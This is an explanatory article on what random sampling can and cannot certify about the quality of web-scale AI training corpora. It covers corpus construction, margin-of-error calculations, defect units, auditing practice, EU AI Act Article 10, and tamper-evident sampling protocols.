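# What statistical sampling can certify about the quality of web-scale training data

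## Web-scale corpora, the claims made about them, and what a random sample is

A training corpus is the collection of documents, or of images paired with captions, from which an AI model learns. The largest ones come from the public web. The main corpus behind Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, holds 3.87 billion documents (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Reading them for one minute each, without sleep, would take one person more than seven thousand years. Developers, dataset curators and governments nevertheless describe such collections as free of errors, representative or unbiased, or demand that they be so. Testing these descriptions requires inspecting some of the documents and drawing conclusions about the rest. Engineers, auditors and survey statisticians have studied this kind of inference for most of a century, and they know fairly precisely when it is sound.

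### How developers build a web corpus

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that uses an automated program to crawl the web, saves the pages it reaches and gives the archive away. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, collected over two weeks. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new, so a developer who pools several years of crawls holds many copies of the same page.

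The developer receives raw page code, including menus and advertisements. The Olmo team took 104 of these crawls, up to the end of 2024, and first ran a program that extracts the readable text. They then dropped pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages that a language classifier did not label as English. After that they removed exact copies, then near-copies (such as the same article under a different header), then repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one occurrence of each. Comparing whole documents misses these repeated passages. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a drop-down menu of month names that appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl, and only a search for exact matching strings found it.

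| Step in building the Olmo 3 corpus | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages before filtering | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters, English only | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection for the training mix | 3.15 billion |

The last row is the result of mixing. The team sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 grades of quality based on a classifier's score. They trained many very small models on different blends and used the results to predict which blend would do best on a set of test tasks. They also added academic papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. Mixing can repeat a source as well as reduce it. The team's pool held 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages (a token is a word or a piece of one),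 and the final mix holds 152 billion. The average page of that kind therefore appears four or five times, along with any mistakes on it.

Each of these steps involves judgment, so two competent teams can start with the same crawl and end with quite different corpora. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with 184.9 billion Common Crawl documents, which exact deduplication and a blocklist cut to 39.1 billion. The usual filtering rules would have left 12.7 billion. Li and colleagues thought these rules too harsh on mathematical and technical pages, so they loosened them and kept 34.2 billion. They then used a model that scored the writing to cut the number to 23.2 billion.

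Image collections are built in a similar way, but checking them is more complicated. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its curators released a table of web addresses and captions but not the images, so each user has to download them. Because pages disappear and change, two users may well end up with different images for the same dataset. Anyone checking the dataset must first save a copy and say which copy the check covers.

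Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, describes in *FineWeb* how it built a corpus of that name. The paper reserves the term web-scale for corpora of more than about 100 billion tokens. Current corpora are far larger. The Olmo 3 mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports training its model on 20.7 trillion. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) offers about 30 trillion in nearly 200 languages, refined from 7.2 petabytes of web archives. These counts depend partly on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026) recounted the Olmo 3 mix with a different tokenizer and got 6.35 trillion, though it also kept some repeated passages that the Olmo recipe removes.

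### Free of errors, representative, unbiased

On June 20, 2025, Elon Musk announced a plan to have Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then to retrain Grok on the result (Ngo, 2025). The rewriting was to consist of "adding missing information and deleting errors", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*. This promise about a future corpus is a clear instance of the claim that data can be *free of errors*. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires something similar, with qualifications, of the data behind high-risk systems. People who assemble web data tend to be more modest. For example, Hong and colleagues quote the CommonPool curators, who thought it "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset".

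Calling a corpus *representative* means claiming that it stands for something larger than itself. *DHPLT* (2026), which presents a set of corpora for studying how words change meaning, says that Common Crawl and the Internet Archive are saving "representative slices" of the web. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* is more cautious, but it too calls the data "a sample of the web" and describes keeping a randomly selected part of each site. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) disagrees, concluding that Common Crawl is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it, because an automated process decides which domains get priority. In Common Crawl's usage, "sample" means little more than "part", which is weaker than the statistical meaning.

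Claims that something is *unbiased* are often about the model, not the corpus. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) instructs US federal agencies on an executive order under which the language models they buy should produce outputs "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas". Because this requirement is about what the model writes, a vendor could not show that it meets it by inspecting training documents, however many.

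All three words depend on what counts as bad. Hugging Face concedes that "high quality" is not a well-defined term, nor always something a human reader can see in a document. The Mozilla Foundation notes that Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in its archive because some researchers study it, but a chatbot developer would count the same pages as bad. A check can begin only after someone has defined the property that makes a document bad. That property is called a *defect*, and the *defect rate* is the share of documents in the corpus that have it. The *inspector*, which may be a person, a classifier or a language model, decides whether a given document is defective.

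### The simple random sample

A computer can scan a whole corpus for some defects, though this can take a lot of computing time. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, cite a case in which indexing 83 terabytes of text took 99 days on a 128-core machine. Other defects can be found only by careful reading, which is infeasible for a whole corpus, so the checker reads a sample.

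In a *simple random sample*, every set of documents of the chosen size has the same chance of selection. One way to draw it is to number the documents from 1 to N, have a computer generate n different random numbers in that range, and inspect the documents with those numbers. The first thousand documents in the first file are not a simple random sample, and neither are a thousand chosen because they looked suspicious. A random sample can still be unrepresentative, but because the checker knows the chance of every possible draw, probability theory gives the chance that the sample differs from the corpus by any given amount.

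The calculation is short. Score each document 1 if it is defective and 0 if it is sound, and let p be the defect rate of the corpus. A document drawn at random scores 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below the average with probability 1 − p. The mean squared distance from the average, which statisticians call the variance, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², and this simplifies to p(1 − p). When the checker averages n independent scores, the variance shrinks by a factor of n. The square root of what remains is the standard error, the typical distance between the defect rate in the sample and the defect rate in the corpus:

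standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Suppose an inspector reads 1,000 documents and finds 50 defective, a rate of 5 percent. The inspector doesn't know the true rate, p, and uses the sample's 0.05 instead. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), about 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points. In samples of this size, about 95 percent of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the result is 5 percent, plus or minus about 1.4 points.

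The formula leaves out the corpus size, N. The checker never inspects the same document twice, so the draws are not quite independent, and the exact formula multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). For a sample of 1,000 from a corpus of a million documents, this factor is 0.9995, and for ten billion documents it is even closer to 1. The table gives the margin in percentage points at a defect rate of 5 percent.

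| Documents in the corpus | 100 inspected | 1,000 inspected | 10,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | ± 4.26 | ± 1.32 | ± 0.30 |
| 1 million | ± 4.27 | ± 1.35 | ± 0.43 |
| 10 billion | ± 4.27 | ± 1.35 | ± 0.43 |

If one document in twenty is defective, a single random draw has a one in twenty chance of hitting a defective one, whether the corpus fills a shelf or a data centre. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of draws, and halving the margin of error requires reading four times as many documents.

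Corpus size does matter when someone using the data cares about the number of bad documents rather than their share. In the Olmo 3 mix of 3.87 billion documents, a margin of error of 1.35 percentage points is about 52 million documents in either direction.

The finite-population correction matters when the collection is small. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, study batches of labelled data, where a sample may include a large part of the batch. They warn against the simple formula once n exceeds about a tenth of N, because it can then call for many more inspections than necessary. A thousand documents out of ten billion are far below that limit. Their warning about rates close to zero does apply to web corpora. The plus-or-minus interval behaves badly there, and gives an absurd margin of zero when the inspector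 finds no defects. At 50 defects in 1,000 the problem is slight. The exact method that Klie and colleagues recommend gives an interval of roughly 3.7 to 6.5 percent, compared with 3.6 to 6.4 from the formula.

For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers read between 50 and 1,000 randomly chosen documents in each of 23 languages and mark, among other things, those with leftover menus, truncated text and similar artefacts. The 95 percent interval for the share of documents with artefacts was 15 to 23 percent in the Spanish part, which has 725 million documents, and 4 to 11 percent in the Galician part, which has 4 million. The intervals are about equally wide because their width depends on the number of documents read and the defect rates. The Spanish part is some 180 times as large, but this has almost no effect on the width.

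### Factories, audits and surveys

People use the formula for different purposes. Acceptance sampling developed in manufacturing. Klie and colleagues trace it to a 1943 paper by Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and to the US military, which used it to judge equipment on delivery. To decide whether to accept a crate of fuses, a buyer tests a set number of them and refuses the crate if too many fail. Because the method does not estimate the defect rate, it can require fewer inspections. Klie and colleagues needed up to 50 percent fewer than with confidence intervals that offered similar guarantees.

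Financial auditors must judge whether a set of accounts, with perhaps millions of entries, contains errors that are large enough as a whole to mislead someone who relies on it. They draw a sample of entries, check each against an invoice or receipt, project the errors they find onto the full accounts, and compare the total with a threshold set in advance. The size of the errors matters as well as their number. Auditors also consider what they know of the company's controls and confirmations from banks and customers.

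Survey statisticians try to describe a population, such as the adults of a country, by questioning a few thousand of its members. In 1934 the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman argued that random selection, rather than the researcher's choice of typical cases, justifies generalizing from the sample to the population. Survey researchers later thought carefully about the list they sample from, because a telephone poll can't reach people without telephones, no matter how many numbers the interviewers dial. They call the resulting error coverage error.

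A random sample supports conclusions only about the collection it was drawn from. A thousand documents from the Olmo 3 training mix are evidence about that mix. They are not evidence about the pool behind it, because the mix repeats the pool's mathematical pages four or five times, and they are still less evidence about Common Crawl, the web, or the sentences the finished model will write. Related collections can differ widely. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the Chinese vocabulary in a corpus came from pornography, gambling and similar spam. For the Chinese parts of eleven open corpora, several of them derived from Common Crawl, the estimates ranged from 0.50 to 83.38 percent. In Common Crawl itself, the share was about 35 percent in the 2024 snapshot and almost 80 percent in the 2026 one, so an accurate audit of the first would have been wrong about the second by some 45 points.

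Drawing more documents from a corpus cannot show how much is missing from it. When fluent speakers read the Bosnian part of HPLT 3.0, they found that between 66 and 75 percent of it was in another language, mostly Serbian. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise, but it could not show how much Bosnian writing the crawlers never reached.

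## Turning a claim about data into one a sample can test

Sampling can't test the claim that a corpus has "few errors" until someone defines an error and says how many are too many. Before drawing a sample, the checker and the people who will rely on the result have to agree on what counts as a defect, what unit to count, and which collection the result will describe. They also have to set a tolerable rate, the highest defect rate they will accept. Finally, they have to decide how often they will accept each of two wrong verdicts, passing a corpus with too many defects and failing one that is good enough.

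### The defect

The word "error" can mean a false statement, a garbled character, a caption under the wrong picture or a Serbian page labelled as Bosnian, so inspectors need to know which of these to mark. They will also soon meet unclear cases, such as a 2012 page that names a prime minister who has since left office, a novel that describes events that never happened, or a fact-checking site that repeats a rumour in order to refute it. Careful inspectors will disagree about all three unless they have written rules. Someone has to write those rules before drawing the sample, because a checker who settles such cases after seeing it can push the error rate up or down, perhaps without noticing.

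The rule should also cover documents that the inspector can't judge, such as a corrupt file or an image behind a dead link. Financial auditing has a convention for this in *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under the standard, an auditor testing whether staff followed a required procedure should ordinarily count a selected item as a failure if they can't examine it.

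Auditors also distinguish a skipped procedure from a wrong entry in the accounts. A payment that lacks the required approval may still be proper, so the PCAOB expects wrong entries to be rarer than skipped procedures. Similarly, a web page that the spam filter should have removed may still be accurate. But there is no reason to expect factual errors in a corpus to be rarer than filtering failures, because a page can meet every filter's criteria and still be false.

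### The unit and the population

A defect rate depends on the unit being counted. Suppose a checker reads 100 documents and finds 3 defective. Those 3 have 10,000 tokens each, and the other 97 have 1,000 each. The defect rate is 3 percent by document but about 24 percent by token, because the defective documents hold 30,000 of the 127,000 tokens. If the only defect in each of those documents is one false sentence, and every sentence has 20 tokens, then 3 of 6,350 sentences are false, or about 0.05 percent. If the 3 defective documents come from one website and the others come from 97 different ones, then 1 of 98 websites supplied all the defects, or about 1 percent.

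| Unit | Defective | Total | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Token (all tokens of a defective document) | 30,000 | 127,000 | 23.6% |
| Sentence | 3 | 6,350 | 0.05% |
| Source | 1 | 98 | 1.0% |

All four figures are correct descriptions of the same hundred documents. The first two are linked by a simple rule:

token rate = document rate × (average length of defective documents ÷ average length of all documents)

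If 3 percent of documents are defective and these average 10,000 tokens, while all documents average 1,270, the share of tokens in defective documents is 0.03 × 10,000 / 1,270, or 0.236. The document rate and the token rate are equal only if defective documents are of average length. When defective documents are shorter than average, the token rate is lower. For example, if a fifth of the documents are spam pages of 200 tokens and the rest have 1,000 tokens each, spam makes up 20 percent of the documents but under 5 percent of the tokens.

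The right unit to count depends on the harm. A model trains on tokens, so a developer who worries about wasting computation on junk text should count tokens. For a leaked passport scan, the length of the page is irrelevant, so the document is a better unit. Permission to use text often covers a whole website, which makes the source the natural unit for licensing. For factual accuracy, there is a good case for counting sentences, because counting documents penalises long ones. If one sentence in a thousand is false, and the false ones are scattered at random, about 5 percent of 50-sentence pages contain at least one, compared with 39 percent of 500-sentence pages, even though both have the same error rate per sentence.

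The checker must then say whether the result describes the crawl, the filtered pool or the final training mix, and in which version. If the mix repeats some pages, as the Olmo 3 mix does with mathematics, the checker also has to say whether a page counts once or each time it appears. The right collection to sample depends on the question. An auditor can't find debts that a company left out of its books by sampling the debts in the books. The PCAOB suggests sampling later payments instead, because a payment for an unrecorded purchase will show up there. Similarly, to find what a corpus is missing, a checker can start from an outside list, such as a library catalogue, and look up its entries in the corpus.

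### How auditors set a tolerable error

Auditors base their threshold on materiality, the amount of error that would mislead a reader of the financial statements. For each account, they set a *tolerable misstatement*, the most money that could be misstated there without making the statements materially wrong when combined with errors elsewhere. If an auditor samples only part of an account, the PCAOB ordinarily expects a lower figure for that part, to leave room for errors in the rest.

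Suppose an account of $1 million has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. If the errors in the sample project to $10,000 for the whole account, the auditor can be reasonably confident that the true misstatement is below $50,000. If they project to an amount close to but below $50,000, the auditor may have to conclude that the risk of a larger misstatement is too high, because another sample could easily have given an estimate above the limit.

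Users of a corpus can also work backwards from the harm they want to avoid to the defect rate they can accept. This rate has to come from evidence about how the defect affects a model, not from the sample. For example, they could train small models on text with known amounts of the defect, an approach similar to the one the Olmo 3 team used to choose its blend of topics.

Auditors accept some uncertainty because removing it would take too much time and money. The PCAOB tells them to weigh the cost and time of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong conclusion from a sample. If those consequences are too serious, they have to examine all the data. Within one account, auditors often check every entry that could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement and sample the rest. Someone checking a corpus could similarly review each of the few websites that supply the most text,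 and run an automated scan of the whole corpus for material that is unacceptable even once.

The remaining uncertainty can produce two kinds of mistake. The *risk of wrong acceptance* is the chance of passing a corpus whose defect rate exceeds the tolerable rate. The *risk of wrong rejection* is the chance of failing a corpus that is good enough. In one PCAOB example, an auditor checks whether staff followed a procedure, with a tolerable failure rate of 5 percent. If 60 items contain no failures, the auditor may accept. If they contain two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk of accepting is too high. When staff skip the procedure 5 percent of the time, the chance that 60 random items contain no failures is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent, which is the risk of wrong acceptance at the tolerable rate. When they skip it only 1 percent of the time, about 12 percent of samples will still contain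 two or more failures, and the auditor will wrongly reject.

Auditors worry more about wrongly accepting a claim than about wrongly rejecting one. A wrong rejection leads to extra work that usually reveals the error, but after a wrong acceptance nobody looks again. Corpus developers are in much the same position. A team that rejects a sound corpus will probably read more documents, while a team that accepts a bad one will start training.

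How small the risk of wrong acceptance should be depends on what else the checker knows. The PCAOB gives a formula that some auditors use for planning:

risk allowed for the sample = total risk ÷ (A × B × C)

A is the chance that a material error arises, B the chance that the company's controls miss it, and C the chance that the auditor's other tests miss it. For a total risk of 5 percent, with A at 100 percent, B at 50 percent and C at 30 percent, the sample may have a 33 percent risk of missing the error. If there are no controls or other tests to rely on, the allowed risk falls to 5 percent. The same is true for someone who knows only what the sample shows about a corpus. The PCAOB warns auditors against borrowing risk levels from other fields, because an audit combines many related tests. For the same reason, a corpus checker shouldn't borrow an auditor's 33 percent.

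### Why a sample can refute "free of errors" but not confirm it

A developer who claims that a corpus has no errors has in effect set the tolerable defect rate at zero. One defective document disproves the claim, and a second reader can settle any dispute in minutes by looking at that document. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one defective one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the defect rate. Oepen and colleagues report that 15 percent or more of the documents in the Spanish part of HPLT 3.0 contain leftover menus and similar artefacts. At 15 percent, ten random documents have an 80 percent chance of including one, so a few minutes' reading would probably be enough to refute a claim that this text was clean.

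A sample cannot confirm the claim, because a defect could be in the unread part of the corpus. Suppose that exactly one of the 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 mix were defective. A random sample of a million documents would have about one chance in 3,900 of including it. The chance equals the share of the corpus sampled, n/N, so a 95 percent chance of finding the document requires reading 95 percent of the corpus. Even a complete inspection would prove the claim only if the inspectors missed nothing, and the PCAOB notes that auditors can test every transaction and still overlook a misstatement.

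A sample with no defects makes a high defect rate implausible. It supports a statement such as "at most 0.1 percent of documents are defective, with 95 percent confidence". A larger sample can lower that limit, but never to zero.

### What Article 10 of the AI Act asks for

Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data sets for high-risk AI systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be complete and "free of errors", but only "to the best extent possible" and "in view of the intended purpose". European legislators therefore did not require literally error-free data, and each qualifier changes what a checker would have to show.

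"Sufficiently" allows for degrees, so a data set can comply without matching its target perfectly. The article gives no figure for how close the match must be, but it does identify the target. The data's statistical properties must suit the people on whom the provider (the Act's term for whoever develops the system and puts it on the market) intends the system to be used. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the purpose requires. For a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs in Portugal, that points to Portuguese applicants rather than the web as a whole. Paragraph 2 requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, so they have to define the target population anyway.

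"To the best extent possible" applies to both freedom from errors and completeness. On a natural reading, it requires the best result the provider could achieve. One bad document in a sample therefore doesn't prove a breach, and a low defect rate doesn't prove compliance if a cheap, well-known step would have removed most of the remaining errors. A sample can show how many errors remain, but judging how many the provider could have avoided requires looking at which filters it tried, what they cost and what comparable teams achieve.

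Under the phrase "in view of the intended purpose", which errors count depends on what the system is for. Spelling mistakes hardly matter in a system that ranks job applications by experience, but wrong job titles do. A general web corpus has no single purpose, so nobody can list its legally relevant defects until someone builds a particular system with it. Paragraph 3 also allows a provider to meet the requirements with a combination of data sets, so a checker needs to ask which combination the provider intends to use.

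The European Commission's summary above the legal text omits the qualifiers and describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". A company that copied this wording into a supply contract would be demanding something no supplier could demonstrate by sampling. The Commission adds that its summaries have no legal force.

Article 10 covers high-risk systems whose development involves training a model on data. For high-risk systems built without training, it covers only the test data. High-risk systems are either those in the Act's Annex III, with uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, or those that are regulated products under Annex I or safety components of such products. Most developers who train on billions of web pages are making general-purpose models, for which the Act has separate rules. Both sets of rules become relevant when someone builds a high-risk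 system, such as a recruitment tool, on top of a general-purpose model. Legislators did not specify in Article 10 whether the duty then extends to the web pages used to train the model or only to the data that the tool's provider added.

No provider has to comply yet. The requirements were due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2026 and to Annex I products from August 2027. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. It also stopped Article 10 from applying directly to machinery, and the Commission is to add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November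 2027 and keeps its design may therefore never have to meet Article 10, unless its provider intends it for public authorities, in which case the deadline is 2 August 2030.

### The missing numbers

Legislators left the detail to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the authorities must then prove that the system breaks the law.

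The standard on data, prEN 18284, is behind schedule. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that the drafters reviewed it at a three-day workshop in January 2026 and hoped to send it to the Commission by 15 June. Public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, comes after that. The Luxembourg government's data sheet for July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed the standard as under development. By then CEN and CENELEC had published the standard on quality management, although its draft had drawn 1,288 comments and failed to win approval in an enquiry that closed in January. The draft on risk management reached public enquiry in Germany in September, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

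Drafts are confidential, but the drafters' public material suggests that prEN 18284 will not set a tolerable rate. *Artificial Intelligence*, the project page at DIN, the German standards institute, describes "metrics and methodology" for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, and mentions no limits. Davenport (2025), the working group's convenor, outlined the draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, with headings on governance, methods for raw data and annotations, release and maintenance. In the companion draft on bias, the heading for measures of bias carried the note "help welcomed". The committee had also decided not to standardise a neighbouring paragraph on sensitive personal data, and one reason Davenport gave was that a phrase like "strictly necessary" is hard to standardise. The phrase "to the best extent possible" is no easier to standardise.

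In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted the standard to set criteria for choosing data quality metrics and to specify the evidence providers need to justify their choices. They didn't ask for fixed limits on data either. On accuracy, a separate topic, they doubted that anyone could prescribe metrics and thresholds for every system. If the drafters follow this advice, each provider will set its own tolerable rate and defend it. Germany's cybersecurity office has drafted a catalogue of ten quality criteria with 143 metrics and methods, according to heise's *Data quality*, but a provider who picks a metric from such a list still has to decide what value counts as a fail. China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, by contrast, does set a pass mark.

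### Which claims a sample can test

The table applies these choices to the kinds of claims that developers, buyers and regulators make. The percentages are illustrations, and every testable claim also needs the two risks specified.

| Claim | Can a sample test it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 percent of the documents contain leftover menu text | Yes | The claim fixes the defect, the unit and the limit, and an inspector can see the defect on the page |
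| At most 1 percent of the tokens are in the wrong language | Yes | The checker records the length of each sampled document as well as its language |
| The corpus contains personal data | Yes, if it is true | One find proves it, but a clean sample cannot disprove it |
| The corpus is of high quality | After rewording | "At most 10 percent of documents fail this written checklist" |
| The corpus is free of errors | After rewording | "At most 0.1 percent of documents contradict this reference work" |
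| The corpus is representative | After rewording, with outside data | The checker needs a named population, a trait to compare and a figure for that trait from elsewhere |
| The curators removed errors as far as possible | Only in part | A sample measures what is left, and the rest depends on what better methods would have removed |
| Nothing important is missing | No | A missing document has no chance of selection |
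| A model trained on the corpus will be unbiased | No | The claim is about the model's output |

Rewording a claim so that a sample can test it always weakens it. Unlike "free of errors", the claim "at most 0.1 percent of documents contradict this reference work" allows some errors, covers only the subjects that the reference work treats, and depends on the reference work being right. A buyer may find the reworded claim too weak to be useful, and it is better to learn this before paying inspectors to read thousands of pages.

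Some claims combine parts that need different tests. Musk planned both to add missing information to Grok's training data and to delete errors from it. A sample could test whether the errors had been deleted once xAI had said what it counts as an error and how many may remain. To test whether the missing information had been added, a checker would need a list of what the data should contain, compiled without using the rewritten corpus.

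## Drawing the sample

Once the checker and the user of the data have agreed on the defect, the unit and the tolerable rate, someone has to choose which documents the inspectors read. If the supplier of the corpus chooses them, the inspection may reveal very little about the rest. A supplier whose corpus is one-fifth spam still has billions of sound pages and can hand over a thousand of them. An honest supplier can also bias the sample, for instance when an engineer swaps a few embarrassing pages for more typical ones.

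### Fixing the corpus before the draw

A draw that both sides can trust has five steps.

1. The developer freezes the corpus by saving a copy, under a version name, that nobody will change.
2. The developer lists every document in that copy. This list is the *sampling frame*, and a document missing from it has no chance of selection. Each entry needs an identifier of its own. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, audited the Slovak part of Hugging Face's multilingual corpus FineWeb2 and found 13 identifiers that occurred twice among 26.5 million documents.
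3. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the list. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 32-byte number. Changing one comma in the file gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. The developer puts each document's hash on the list, hashes the list and publishes the result.
4. Both sides wait for a random seed, the starting number for a computer's random number generator. It has to come from a source that neither side controls, and it must not exist until the fingerprint is public.
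5. A program uses the seed to pick n positions on the list, and the inspectors read the documents there. Anyone with the seed and the list can repeat the draw and check each document against its hash.

The developer has to publish the corpus's fingerprint before the seed is known. If the developer knew the seed before finishing the list, a short script could move the bad documents to positions that the draw will skip. A developer who could edit the corpus after the draw might clean the thousand selected documents in an afternoon, making the sample look perfect while leaving billions of other pages unchanged. Publishing the fingerprint first makes such edits detectable, because a cleaned document no longer matches its hash.

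Election auditors have long rolled dice in public to get a random seed. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) instead uses a randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes a new random value every three seconds. Several independent servers record when the supplier registered the fingerprint, and the value that picks the sample is published only after that time. NIST, the US standards institute, also has a public beacon, and its suggested uses include sampling random lots for quality measurement.

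The list of hashes for a web corpus is large. The format that Karamuk and colleagues use needs about 67 bytes per document, or some 260 gigabytes for the Olmo 3 mix. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a more compact fingerprint called a Merkle tree. A program hashes the documents, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single number, the root, remains. Changing any document changes the root. To prove that one document belongs to the corpus, the developer discloses its hash and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, while the other documents stay private. The proof for a document in the Olmo 3 mix, which has 3.87 billion documents, needs 32 neighbouring hashes.

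A supplier can still cheat by drawing several samples in secret. Reordering the list produces a new fingerprint and therefore a new sample, so the supplier can try several orders and publish only the most favorable result. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the odds for a sample of 100 from 1,000 items, 10 of which are bad. A single draw misses all the bad items about 35 percent of the time. With five secret attempts, the chance that at least one misses them all is 88 percent. To prevent this, their protocol has the two sides agree on a name for the audit beforehand. Each server accepts only one fingerprint under that name, and the user of the data asks the servers which one they hold.

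The supplier may also fail to produce some of the selected documents. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 are unavailable, supposedly for privacy reasons, and the inspectors find 10 defects in the other 970. The defect rate is about 1 percent without the missing documents and 4 percent if they count as defective. Karamuk and colleagues count them as defective, because otherwise a supplier could withhold the worst documents. When auditors test amounts of money, the PCAOB requires them to look for other evidence only if treating every missing item as wrong would change the verdict.

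None of this proves that the model trained on the frozen list. A supplier could freeze a cleaned copy and train on the original, or pad the list. If a billion pages have a 10 percent defect rate and the supplier adds a billion clean pages not used in training, a fair sample will show a rate of about 5 percent. The checker needs training records to rule out either.

### Sampling each language or source separately

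A simple random sample roughly follows the proportions of the corpus, so a language with 1 percent of the documents gets about ten pages in a thousand. That is too few to judge the language by. In *stratified* sampling, the checker divides the list into groups, such as languages or sources, draws a random sample from each, and combines the results. If W₁ is the first group's share of the corpus, p₁ its defect rate and n₁ the number of pages read from it, then

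estimated defect rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

standard error = √( W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + … )

Suppose 90 percent of a corpus is English, with a defect rate of 2 percent, and the rest is in a smaller language, with a defect rate of 40 percent. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40, or 5.8 percent. The table compares three ways to choose 1,000 pages to read, with 95 percent margins of error in percentage points.

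| Design | English pages | Pages in the smaller language | Margin, whole corpus | Margin, smaller language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 900 | about 100 | ± 1.45 | about ± 9.6 |
| Stratified, in proportion | 900 | 100 | ± 1.26 | ± 9.6 |
| Stratified, half each | 500 | 500 | ± 1.18 | ± 4.3 |

Fixing the number of pages per language prevents the sample from containing too many pages from the worse language by chance. Reading more of the smaller language also helps, since its pages vary more in quality. But the weights are essential. Without them, the half-and-half sample would give a defect rate of 21 percent, or about 210 in 1,000. Auditors do the equivalent of weighting when they sort entries into groups, such as large and small amounts. The PCAOB has them project the errors for each group separately and then add the results.

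Grouping also lets developers compare sources. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, split an earlier release of the HPLT corpus into four groups by archive (Common Crawl or the Internet Archive) and age. They read 50 random documents from each group in each of 22 languages. Text that looked unnatural was about half as common in the newer Common Crawl pages as in the other three groups. They wanted this comparison to choose crawls for the next release, and an overall average could not have provided it.

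The best-known audit of this kind, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), covered 205 language-specific collections from five public datasets. OSCAR and mC4 contain plain text in many languages, while CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix contain sentences paired with translations. Fifty-one volunteers, who together knew about 70 languages, checked 100 random lines from each collection, or every line if there were fewer. They marked each line as correct, a wrong translation, the wrong language or not language at all. When no volunteer knew the language, they used dictionaries and web searches.

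Fifteen of the 205 samples contained no correct sentences, and 87 had fewer than half usable. Much of mC4's "Shona", a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, was Kinyarwanda, and much of its "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. These failures had attracted little attention, partly because the usual averages hide them. Kreutzer and colleagues averaged the share of correct sentences in two ways.

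| Dataset | Languages audited | Correct, every language counting equally | Correct, languages weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% |

A sentence drawn at random from all of mC4 has a more than 63 percent chance of coming from one of its eight largest languages, all of which are nearly clean. The weighted figure of 93 percent is therefore a fair description of mC4's sentences taken together, but it is of little use to someone building a Shona translator.

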